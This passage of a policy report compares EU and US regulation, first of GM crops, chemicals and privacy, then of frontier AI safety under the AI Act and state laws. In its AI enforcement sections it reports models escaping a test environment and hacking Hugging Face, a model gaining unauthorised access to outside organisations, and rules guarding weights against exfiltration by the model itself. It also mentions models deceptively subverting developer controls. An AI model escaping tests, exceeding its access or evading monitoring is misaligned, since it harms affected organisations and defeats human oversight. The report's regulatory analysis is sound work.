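Graham Greenleaf, who has surveyed privacy laws for many years, counted 172 countries with data privacy laws by early 2025, including the EU's 27 members and some self-governing territories. He counted general privacy laws whether or not they resemble the GDPR, and there is no agreed test for how close a law must be to qualify as a copy. About 120 of the laws existed by early 2017, before the GDPR took effect. Many drew on the EU's 1995 directive or on a 1981 Council of Europe treaty that the directive built on.

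The GDPR's influence is still easy to see in other countries' laws. Brazil's 2018 law follows it closely, with similar individual rights and legal reasons for using data. Thailand and Kenya passed similar laws in 2019. China's 2021 law borrows much of the GDPR's structure for companies but does little to restrain the state, which shows that a country can copy the text without adopting its purpose. India's 2023 law is shorter and gives the government wide powers to exempt itself.

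Adequacy explains some of these choices. Japan agreed to extra protections for European data before its adequacy decision in 2019, and South Korea strengthened its privacy regulator in 2020 before receiving one in 2021. Britain kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU. When it loosened parts of the law in 2025, ministers took care not to lose its adequacy status, which the Commission renewed that December.

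But the Commission has recognised only about 16 countries and territories, roughly a tenth of those outside the EU that have privacy laws. They include small ones such as Guernsey and the Faroe Islands. Some of the others may have passed laws in the hope of recognition, but this cannot have been the main reason everywhere, since many governments did not apply for it or did not fund a regulator that could meet the standard.

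Schwartz (2019), in *Global Data Privacy*, disputes the usual view that the EU imposes its privacy law through market power. He describes adequacy talks as collaborative and attributes much of the law's spread to how easily other countries could adopt its model. One general statute covering both companies and government is simpler to copy than a collection of American sector laws. Engler of Brookings instead emphasises multinational companies, which he thinks oppose national rules that conflict with processes they have already standardised. That is plausible, but the timing fits imitation better, because dozens of countries had adopted European-style laws before 2018, when most large companies changed their policies. The GDPR therefore had a strong de jure effect outside the United States, mainly through imitation and partly through adequacy. There is much less evidence for Bradford's lobbying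 route.

### Why the United States has no general privacy law

*Transatlantic Data Privacy Law* (Schwartz and Peifer, 2017) contrasts European privacy law, which treats the individual as a holder of fundamental rights, with American law, which treats the individual as a consumer trading information in a market. U.S. federal law restricts the use of particular kinds of data, such as health records. Otherwise it mostly lets companies set their own terms, and the FTC acts if they deceive people. But this tradition alone cannot explain why Congress has not passed a general privacy law, because many states with the same tradition have passed one.

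California was the first US state to pass a broad privacy law, for largely local reasons. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, gathered enough signatures to put a privacy measure to the state's voters. Legislators passed a law in about a week that June so that he would withdraw the measure. The law lets Californians find out what a company holds about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. Unlike the GDPR, it does not require companies to have a legal reason before they collect data.

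*Catalyzing Privacy Law* (Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran, 2019) argues that California, more than Brussels, prompted the wave of state privacy bills. It finds that the GDPR affected companies operating in the United States but had little effect on federal or state law. The wording of the state laws mostly supports this. Virginia's 2021 law uses the GDPR's terms "controller" and "processor" and requires similar risk assessments, but it lets companies use most data until a customer objects. Reuters reported that Amazon had drafted the Virginia bill. Most states that passed laws later followed Virginia's model more closely than California's.

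By the end of 2025, 19 states had broad privacy laws, or 20 counting Florida's narrower one. States resumed adding to the patchwork in the first half of 2026, according to Law360's *Top Privacy And AI Developments Of 2026* (2026). The laws differ in ways that matter to companies. Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data, such as health information, while most states allow it with consent. California has a dedicated privacy agency, while the other states rely mainly on their attorneys general. Only California's broad law lets individuals sue, and only over certain data breaches.

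Large companies, including Microsoft, Facebook and Apple, asked Congress for a national privacy law, according to an article from Columbia Business School. In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg called for more countries to adopt rules in line with the GDPR. This comes closer to the lobbying Bradford describes than anything in the history of REACH. But industry groups wanted a federal law largely to replace state laws, and they opposed letting individuals sue.

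Those two points have blocked every serious attempt. In July 2022 a House committee approved a general privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California objected that it would override her state's stronger protections, and the full House never voted on it. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the responsible Senate committee, thought its enforcement was too weak. She agreed on a new version with House Republicans in 2024, but House leaders opposed it and the House committee cancelled its vote.

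Congress settled a similar dispute over chemicals in 2016, when companies accepted a stronger regulator in return for limits on state law. The pressure to bargain may be weaker in privacy, since most state laws resemble Virginia's and companies can tolerate them. The de facto effect may also have reduced the demand for a federal law. Davis thinks that companies' voluntary adoption of European terms could make legislation easier to pass, or could weaken support for it by making it seem less necessary. Congress's record since 2018 fits the second possibility better, although the dispute over state laws would probably have caused the same delay even if companies had not adopted European terms.

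### Ireland, fines and delay

Bradford's theory requires regulators who can enforce the rule, and the GDPR gives most of the work on large technology companies to one small country, Ireland. The authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border cases. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok have their main bases in Ireland, and Amazon has its main base in Luxembourg. Five of the largest fines imposed by the end of 2025 came from these two countries, based on the amounts the regulators first announced, which the companies contested.

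| Year | Company | Regulator | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Meta | Ireland | €1.2 billion | Sending Facebook users' data to the United States |
| 2021 | Amazon | Luxembourg | €746 million | Targeted advertising |
| 2025 | TikTok | Ireland | €530 million | Sending data to China, and failing to tell users clearly |
| 2022 | Meta | Ireland | €405 million | Handling of children's data on Instagram |
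| 2023 | Meta | Ireland | €390 million | Personalised advertising without a valid legal reason |

Critics accuse Ireland of going easy on companies that bring it jobs and tax revenue. Its regulator has imposed most of the largest fines, but other national authorities pushed some of them up through the European Data Protection Board. The Irish regulator had proposed no fine in the €1.2 billion case against Meta, and for personalised advertising it had proposed a small fraction of the final amount. Even the €1.2 billion fine was about 1 percent of Meta's annual revenue, well below the 4 percent limit.

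Enforcement has also been slow. Schrems first complained about Facebook's transfers in 2013, and the resulting fine came ten years later. In October 2026 noyb listed 408 of its 890 cases as pending. Decarolis and Firullo find that national authorities interpret the GDPR differently and vary in how closely they supervise, so companies face a fragmented market. In late 2025 the EU adopted deadlines for cross-border cases, but they apply only from 2027.

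Slow enforcement limits how far Europe's privacy rules spread. A company that thinks punishment is unlikely may comply only partly in Europe, and then it has fewer protections to extend elsewhere. In Frankenreiter's sample, sites serving Germany and Britain met an average of 6.13 of the nine requirements in October 2018, up from 1.57 in April. The law clearly changed European websites, but many of their privacy policies still fell short of it.

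### Europe proposes to loosen the GDPR

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR, the rules on cookies and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission expects the package to save businesses 5 billion euros by 2029. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which would have taken some information outside the GDPR. It also proposed making it easier to train AI systems on personal data, after data protection rules had delayed some AI models in Europe.

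The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the existing definition but supported easier AI training and simpler cookie rules (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Rudl (2026) criticised the result from the privacy side in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"). In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, had instead accused the Council of retreating from simplification.

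The package is partly a response to concern about competition with American and Chinese companies, so it partly resembles a race to the bottom. The resemblance is limited because the core rights would remain and American states have been adding privacy rules, not removing them. If Europe does loosen the GDPR, the laws of countries that copied it would stay as they are until their own legislatures changed them, and some could end up stricter than Europe's. The member states must still agree on a final text with the European Parliament.

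## What do the three histories together show about when strict rules spread?

In all three histories, the European rule changed how some companies behaved outside Europe, but Congress did not copy it. The results otherwise differ both between and within the cases. The table lists these results alongside the five conditions that Bradford thinks must all hold before a market's rules spread through trade. The entries for the conditions are judgements, and some scholars would fill them in differently.

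| | GM crops | Chemicals | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market power | High over flax, low over maize | High | High over internet companies, low over local news sites |
| Regulatory capacity | Strong where a test exists | Strong on registration | Uneven, with slow enforcement |
| Preference for strict rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Target that cannot move | Yes | Mostly, though factories can treat parts abroad | Yes |
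| Non-divisibility | High for flax, low for soya | Seldom matters, as registration requires no second version | Low for legal rights, higher for tracking tools |
| De facto result | Strong for flax and wheat, weak for maize and soya | Moderate on testing and records, weak on products | Partial |
| De jure result in the United States | Almost none | Weak | No general federal law; some borrowed terms in state laws |
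| De jure result elsewhere | Strict laws in many importing countries, but Europe's part in them is unclear | Strong in South Korea and Turkey, partial in China | Strong |
| Main company response | Keep growing GM crops and sell Europe what it has approved | Register, and sell the same product everywhere | Give Europeans extra rights |
| Later movement | EU loosened its rules for gene-edited plants in 2026 | US tightened its law in 2016 | US states tightened; EU is considering loosening |

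Europe wanted strict rules in every case, and most of what it regulated could not move elsewhere to avoid them, so these two conditions cannot explain why the results differ. The other three conditions vary mainly within each case, from one crop or website feature to another. Comparisons within a case are the most useful because the law and the public stay the same while the product changes.

### Do companies change more than laws?

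Bradford expects company conduct to spread further than law, and she cites American privacy and food safety rules as examples. She adds that some American farmers grow only the GM varieties that Europe has approved, wherever they sell the crop. Revlon, Unilever and L'Oréal reformulated all their products to be compatible with REACH, and Estée Lauder used a single safety standard for 95 percent of its production. REACH may not fully explain these changes, because the EU regulates cosmetic ingredients mainly through a separate law.

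Within the United States, conduct changed more than federal law in all three cases, although seldom by much. Elsewhere, law often changed first. Dozens of countries passed European-style privacy laws before most large companies changed their policies, and South Korea wrote much of REACH into its own law with no sign that its companies had first adopted the rules and then lobbied for them.

Smaller trading partners copied Europe's rules on chemicals and privacy more readily than the United States did, as is commonly claimed, but GM crops don't fit this pattern. Canada and Argentina joined the American complaint at the WTO, while China and Brazil adopted strict rules. Fear of losing European sales did influence some poorer countries. In 2003 Zambia's president said the country would "rather starve" than accept GM maize from the United States as food aid, partly because the seed might contaminate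 local crops and close Europe to Zambian exports. *Reversed Harmonization or Horizontalization of EU Standards?* (Sinopoli and Purnhagen, 2016) reports this case but also lists India, Egypt, Kenya and South Africa among the developing countries that became more accepting of GM products.

What a country produces explains these choices better than its size. Big exporters of GM crops mostly resisted the European model, while importers could adopt it at foreign farmers' expense. South Korea has a large chemical industry, but its electronics exporters already had to answer European customers' questions about chemicals. The United States was a leading producer in all three industries, so it had more to lose from European rules than almost any other country.

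American states acted before Congress in each case, with Vermont moving first on GM labels, California and Maine on chemicals, and California on privacy. Congress then passed laws on labels and chemicals, and both laws restricted what states could do. On privacy, disagreement over whether to restrict the states has helped to prevent any federal law. But a burst of state activity is a poor sign that American law will come to resemble Europe's. In *The Regulation of Genetically Modified Organisms* (2007), Dorn predicted that American GM policy would become stricter and move closer to Europe's, citing more than 100 bills introduced in state legislatures in 2001. In 2016 Congress passed a labelling law far weaker than the European one.

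### Market size and separate versions

The EU bought only about 8 percent of American farm exports, according to Sinopoli and Purnhagen, but about 70 percent of Canada's flax exports. This helps explain why American maize growers could give up the European market and Canadian flax growers could not. It does not explain why American farmers kept growing GM soya, which Europe bought in large quantities. As the formula predicted, market size matters for compliance inside Europe but has little bearing on conduct elsewhere.

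How easily companies can split a product between markets is a much better predictor of what they do outside the strict jurisdiction. Companies could cheaply limit legal rights to European users of their websites, but running two sets of tracking tools was expensive. Difficulty of splitting is not enough to spread strict rules, though, since GM and non-GM maize were also hard to keep separate and farmers still kept planting GM seed. Predicting what companies will do therefore requires comparing the cost of splitting the product with the cost of following the strict rules everywhere.

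IRGC found no common pattern in how companies respond to different rules. Besides the obvious choices, it describes an intermediate one, in which an industry makes two products to satisfy five standards, and another in which each company in an industry chooses its own response. It concluded that the choice is highly sensitive to production costs. This supports the cost comparison and means that knowing the industry is not enough to predict the result.

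### The beef hormone dispute

The three histories include only one WTO ruling, because the United States never filed a case against REACH or the GDPR. The dispute over hormones in beef is a second, much longer test of whether a ruling makes the stricter side back down.

American ranchers have used growth hormones since the 1950s, because treated cattle grow faster on less feed. About two-thirds of American cattle receive them, according to *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*, a 2017 Congressional Research Service report. European opinion turned against the practice in the 1970s, after reports that French veal producers were illegally using a synthetic hormone and that Italian adolescents were showing hormonal irregularities. The EU began restricting hormones in 1981, and its ban, including on imports, took full effect on 1 January 1989.

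The United States responded with 100 percent tariffs on $93 million of European goods and kept them in place until 1996. It then went to the WTO, where a panel ruled in 1997 that the ban broke trade rules because the EU had not based it on a risk assessment. The EU kept the ban, and the United States brought back 100 percent tariffs in 1999. After commissioning new studies, the EU reissued its law in 2003, banning one hormone permanently and five others provisionally. A mixed WTO ruling in 2008 let both the ban and the American tariffs continue.

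The two governments eventually settled the dispute and left the ban in place. In 2009 the EU agreed to admit beef raised without hormones duty-free, under a quota that came to 45,000 tonnes a year, and the United States suspended its tariffs. American ranchers complained that Australia, Uruguay and Argentina, which also sold under the quota, were filling it. EUbusiness reported that in 2019 the EU set aside 35,000 tonnes for the United States, phased in over seven years, while keeping its standards for imported beef. During negotiations on a general tariff deal in 2025, the Commission called its food safety rules a "clear red line", according to Food Safety News' *EU protects food standards in agreement with U.S* (2025). EU governments gave that deal final approval in June 2026 (The Straits Times' *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline* (2026)).

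The ban has outlasted two rounds of tariffs and a WTO defeat, partly because keeping it put little European trade at risk. WTO rules limit retaliation to roughly the trade that the winning country has lost, and Europe took less than 5 percent of American meat exports in 1988. European cattle farmers, who feared cheaper American beef, also supported the ban.

Some American producers raise hormone-free beef for Europe under a US Department of Agriculture programme that audits their farms and feedlots, while most other ranchers carry on as before. The EU requires little of foreign producers when it regulates only its own farmers. For example, it forbids European farmers to give cows a growth hormone called rBST, but American butter and milk powder are sold in Europe even though American dairies may use the hormone.

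Sinopoli and Purnhagen say that Argentina and Uruguay acted against hormones because of the EU's ban. Argentina's 2004 ban fits that account, but Uruguay's dates from 1978, three years before the EU's first restrictions. Dorn repeats a different claim, that the WTO ruling stopped other countries from banning hormones even though it did not get the EU to lift its ban. Argentina's later ban is evidence against that claim.

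The United States did the same when it was the stricter side. It had banned tuna from fleets that killed many dolphins, and in 1991 Mexico won a case against the ban under the WTO's predecessor. Mexico then chose not to seek formal adoption of the ruling, and in 1992 it signed an accord with the United States and eight other countries to protect dolphins. Sinopoli and Purnhagen conclude from the tuna, beef and GM disputes that WTO law has very little power to restrain a determined regulator.

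That conclusion holds for rulings, but governments may give way before anyone sues. Complaining governments tend to file only the cases they expect to win, and disputes that end quietly leave no judgment to study. The EU changed parts of the draft REACH regulation after foreign objections and suspended its charge on intercontinental flights under the threat of lost aircraft orders, both without a ruling.

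### Other explanations

Food scares help to explain why Europe's food rules became and stayed strict. Dorn lists mad cow disease, the 1999 contamination of Belgian animal feed with dioxins, and repeated outbreaks of foot-and-mouth disease. Distrust can even keep an approved product off the shelves. Syngenta won EU approval for a GM sweetcorn in 2004 but decided not to sell it there, partly because so few Europeans wanted it. But food scares cannot explain REACH, the 1995 privacy directive, or why flax growers and soya growers responded so differently to the same worried customers.

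Lobbying by organised producers is a stronger rival to Bradford's theory, at least for American law. Chemical companies shaped the 2016 reform, internet companies fought over the terms of a privacy law, and most large farm interests defended GM crops. If domestic lobbying explains what Congress did in each case, European influence adds little to the explanation. Lobbying is less useful for explaining conduct, since it does not explain why small websites cut their tracking tools.

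Legal mechanisms matter most for privacy, where an adequacy decision rewards a country for adopting similar law. Europe's GM rules also spread by legal routes, which Dąbrowska-Kłosińska's *The EU and Transnational Regulation of GMO Risks* traces through treaties, international standards bodies and direct cooperation between governments. She also finds influence in the other direction, since the EU drew on work at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, when it designed its codes for identifying GM varieties. Two similar laws may therefore share a source without either being a copy of the other. These mechanisms are useful but not essential, because South Korea followed REACH without a reward like adequacy.

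Of the conditions that help strict rules spread, the ability to detect a breach has the clearest evidence. Triffid flax disrupted trade only once a laboratory test for it existed, although neither the plant nor the rule had changed. With privacy, outsiders can read a company's policy but can rarely see what it does with the data, and compliance is patchy even in Europe. Hormones fall in between. Tests cannot reliably distinguish an added natural hormone from the animal's own, so the beef trade depends on farm audits. Detection is part of what Bradford calls regulatory capacity, but that broad term obscures how much can depend on a single test.

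### How much can three cases prove?

Three chosen cases are weak evidence for any general rule. GM crops, chemicals and privacy are famous because Europe and the United States disagreed about them for so long. Cases where one side quickly copied the other would have drawn less attention, so these three probably understate how often laws cross the Atlantic. Privacy may overstate how often laws spread to the rest of the world, since scholars often choose it because the GDPR has so many imitators. The random sample of regulations that IRGC describes cannot correct either bias, because it measures how strict the rules were, not whether they spread.

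Whether a case meets the conditions is also open to dispute. Bradford treated privacy as hard to divide, but many websites divided it in 2018 with a line of text. Sinopoli and Purnhagen treat GM crops as indivisible in practice, although Canada kept GM canola separate for two years. They call canned tuna divisible and doubt that Europe had much market power over American beef, yet they find signs of a Brussels effect in both cases. A condition is not necessary if the effect can appear without it, and no case can count against the theory if analysts can reclassify the condition after seeing the result.

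Five yes-or-no conditions also allow 32 combinations, and three cases can cover at most three. The cases are not independent either, since they involve the same Congress, the same Commission and overlapping decades. For example, deadlock in Congress could produce weak American imitation in all three cases, whatever Europe did. Comparisons within a case, such as flax with soya, avoid some of these problems. The lessons about companies therefore deserve more confidence than the lessons about legislatures.

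### Lessons that survive

- A large market can make companies comply inside it. They apply the rule elsewhere when that costs less than keeping separate versions. This has the best support, from crops, websites and beef.
- Strict rules have little force where officials cannot detect a breach.
- Company conduct and foreign law can change separately. In the United States conduct moved further than federal law, while in many other countries the law moved first.
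- Governments copy European rules more readily when their own producers have little to lose. A country's size is a poorer guide.
- American states often legislate before Congress, mostly for their own reasons, and a later federal law may limit them.
- A trade ruling rarely makes the stricter side repeal its rule. Pressure on a draft, or on a rule that has only just taken effect, sometimes wins concessions.

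## How far apart are EU and US frontier AI safety rules?

How companies respond to two sets of rules depends partly on how much more the stricter set demands. For frontier AI, it demands moderately more. The EU and the American states that have legislated require much the same work from developers, but their rules differ on which developers must do it and which harms it must cover. European officials also have much stronger powers over a company that does the work badly.

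### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act sorts general-purpose models by the number of floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) used to train them. A developer whose model took at least 10²³ operations must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. At 10²⁵ operations, the model normally becomes a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules, can exempt a model above that threshold or add one below it.

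Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act states these duties broadly, without saying how many tests are enough or which attackers the security must stop.

The Code of Practice supplies such details in its safety and security chapter, and most leading developers have signed it. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, still has all four duties but must show in another way that it meets them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide by the testing organisation METR for developers' staff, quotes guidelines in which the Commission warns such companies to expect more requests for information.

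Under the Code, qualified outsiders should test each new model. It recommends giving them at least 20 working days, and they may need a version of the model with few safety guardrails. A developer can skip this testing if its new model is at least as safe as a comparable one or if the developer cannot find suitable experts. Companies objected that even this went beyond the Act, according to CSIS. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the Code's work on reducing technical risks, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

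The security rules require a signatory to protect its model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy. At a minimum, the signatory must defend them against outside attackers who do not work for a government, against its own staff, and against the model itself, which might copy its weights out of the company.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

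### Three state laws

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. The most extensive duties apply to "large" developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks and secure their model weights. California can fine them up to $1 million for each violation.

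A company breaks California law if it publishes strict safety rules for itself and ignores them, but it may be able to comply by publishing looser rules and following them, which gives its lawyers a reason to promise less. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission can find the company's safety measures themselves inadequate.

New York's RAISE Act, which is not yet in force, uses the same thresholds as California's law and imposes similar duties. It requires more detailed frameworks and generally gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Legislators dropped compulsory outside evaluation and whistleblower protections from the original bill.

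Illinois's SB 315 makes outside scrutiny compulsory. California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it from the final text. California and New York require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois is stricter on this point than the AI Act, which leaves outside testing to the voluntary Code. Audits and evaluations overlap only partly, since an audit usually checks whether a company follows its own procedures, while an evaluation tests the model.

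California's SB 1047 went further than anything the EU considered. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on the operators of large computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

### Federal testing by agreement

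The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under agreements with their developers. In 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Interest in stronger checks rose in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. The White House briefly considered some form of government review before release, but the order it issued in June kept participation voluntary.

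Washington has other powers, however. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The directive was more drastic than anything the AI Office has done, but it covered only those two models and set no safety standard for the rest of the industry.

### The duties side by side

The table draws mainly on the CSIS comparison, with details on security and on Californian fines from Kodama and Chen. The European column combines the Act with the Code, so some of the requirements listed apply only to companies that have signed the Code.

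| Duty | European Union | American states |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write one and keep it up to date | The same in all three |
| Publication | Yes, with redactions or as a summary | Yes, with redactions |
| Assessing and reducing risks | Yes | Yes |
| Outside scrutiny | Outside testing of new models under the Code, with exceptions | Compulsory in Illinois; in California and New York, disclosure of whether the developer used it |
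| Reporting incidents | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days in California and Illinois, 72 hours in New York; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Protecting the weights | Defend against outsiders, insiders and the model itself | In California, publish security practices and follow them |
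| Whistleblowers | Protected by an EU directive and the Code | Protected in California and Illinois; no provision in New York's law |
| Keeping records | Ten years | Generally the life of the model plus five years |
| Licence before release | No | No |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In California, $1 million per violation |

CSIS concludes that developers have longer to report incidents in Europe than under most of the American bills. This is true when Europe is compared with New York, which sets a 72-hour deadline, and for imminent dangers, but Europe requires faster reporting than California in several cases. For example, if a hacker steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt, a signatory of the Code must tell the AI Office within five days. California requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

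### Which models and which harms

CSIS used estimates by the research group Epoch AI to work out which models the thresholds cover. As of May 2026, Epoch listed three models above 10²⁶ operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. By these estimates, the European duties cover about eighteen models, and the Californian duties cover two developers.

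The Californian count is almost certainly too low. Developers rarely publish how much computation they use, so outside estimates miss many recent models. SB 53 also applies as soon as a developer starts a large enough training run. Kodama and Chen name OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as companies that both California and the EU regulate.

The difference in thresholds therefore matters most for smaller developers. A developer with revenue of $200 million that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and sold it in Paris and San Francisco would have all four systemic-risk duties in the EU and none under SB 53. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general ask the legislature to extend the law to smaller developers, but legislators dropped that provision, so California has no counterpart to the AI Office's power to apply the systemic-risk duties to a smaller model.

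Both the EU rules and the US state laws cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The state laws also cover serious crimes that a model commits with little human involvement, such as extortion or theft, while the EU adds harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also mentions threats to fundamental rights. The developer of a model that could mislead voters on a large scale would have to study that risk under the EU rules but not under the state laws.

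The three state laws define a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. CSIS contrasts this with the EU's definition of a serious incident, which includes a single death, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This contrast somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the American definition covers risks that companies must assess in advance, while the European one covers events they must report afterwards. California also requires companies to report much smaller events, including a single death that results from loss of control over a model.

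### Who enforces the European rules?

Developers have had to meet the model duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the meantime, the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, to December 2027, but did not change the enforcement date for frontier models.

The AI Office can now demand documents, examine models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets officials examining a model ask for its source code, its weights, and access to the computers that run it. They may also make the developer switch off any logging that would trace what the examiners do. Outside experts who are independent of the developer can carry out the examination for the Commission.

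The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market in an emergency, before it has opened formal proceedings. To do so, the Commission must provisionally find that the developer has broken the law, and there must be a risk of serious harm. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

The AI Office has few people to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July. About a month earlier, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). The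 two counts may define the unit differently, but both are much smaller than the workforce of any leading developer.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the advocacy group Pour Demain judged the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for strict enforcement, so it has reason to ask for a larger office, but the EU would struggle to examine several developers at once with about 40 specialists. A panel of 60 independent scientists also advises the Office. They serve in a personal capacity and most have university jobs, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, so they can offer expertise more easily than time.

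### From first requests to possible investigations

The AI Office first used its powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent developers formal questions titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their four duties. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

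Virkkunen would not name the recipients but told Euractiv that they included some developers of the most advanced models. The questions covered how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company ignores a first request, the Commission can send a second and then fine it for failing to answer.

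Other questions concerned accidents during testing. During the summer, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which it found insufficient. *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that the Commission had formally demanded information from both by 9 October. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

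In November, the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

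Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which it could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had therefore not opened formal proceedings or fined anyone under the model rules.

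### Does the AI Act cover accidents during testing?

The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may fail because of a research exemption. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. Some lawyers doubt that it does, noting that both sets of incidents happened during testing.

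People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. That may depend on whether each model was already on sale. One of the two that attacked Hugging Face was Sol, which Stan calls OpenAI's flagship model. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, the exemption would be harder to invoke, because it covers only the period before release. The Commission's case would be weaker for an unreleased model.

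SB 53 expressly covers internal use, so California has less of a problem here. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, normally every three months. They must also report incidents in which a model deceptively subverts its developer's controls, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke that behaviour. If the European exemption holds, California will have clearer rules than the EU for the stage when the 2026 accidents happened, though its fines are much smaller.

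Verifying compliance is also difficult. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups wrote that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results. The signatories want stricter enforcement, but their point fits the history of GM flax, in which Europe's rule had little effect until a laboratory test could detect a breach. Access to weights and source code could give the AI Office some ability to check developers' claims, if it has enough specialists.

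### How the gap compares with the older ones

Unlike the GM rules and REACH, the AI Act does not require officials to approve a product, or its maker to register it, before it goes on the market. In this respect, Europe regulates frontier models much as the United States regulates cars.

Both sides also expect developers to produce the safety information themselves. The American chemicals law of 1976 did not expect this. The basic approaches of the EU and US therefore differ less on frontier AI than on GM crops, or on chemicals before Congress reformed that law in 2016.

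Privacy is the closest match, because there too US states have passed laws covering some of what Congress has left unregulated. The state AI laws resemble the Code of Practice more than most state privacy laws resemble the GDPR. Enforcement also differs, because the Commission enforces the AI Act's model rules itself. A company therefore cannot choose its regulator by choosing where in the EU to put its office, as it can under the GDPR. Reports of planned investigations came little more than three months after the first requests, which is quick compared with the Irish privacy cases.

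A developer that follows the Code would need few changes to comply with the three state laws. It would have to send California its summaries on internal use, warn of some dangers sooner, and accept an audit in Illinois. A developer that had prepared only for California would have to do more in Europe, including outside testing and work on manipulation, but it could apply the results to its American customers too. However, only legislators can give American officials the Commission's powers to inspect a model's weights, keep the model off the market or fine its developer 3 percent of turnover.

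## Do frontier AI developers comply worldwide, make separate versions or stay out of Europe?

Most leading developers sell Europeans the same models as everyone else, and at least one publishes a single safety document for European and Californian regulators. Developers have also kept some models and features out of Europe, usually because of privacy law. The firm's choice described earlier explains much of this mixture when applied to each rule separately, because a company can follow one European rule worldwide and another only in Europe.

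### Duties that follow the model

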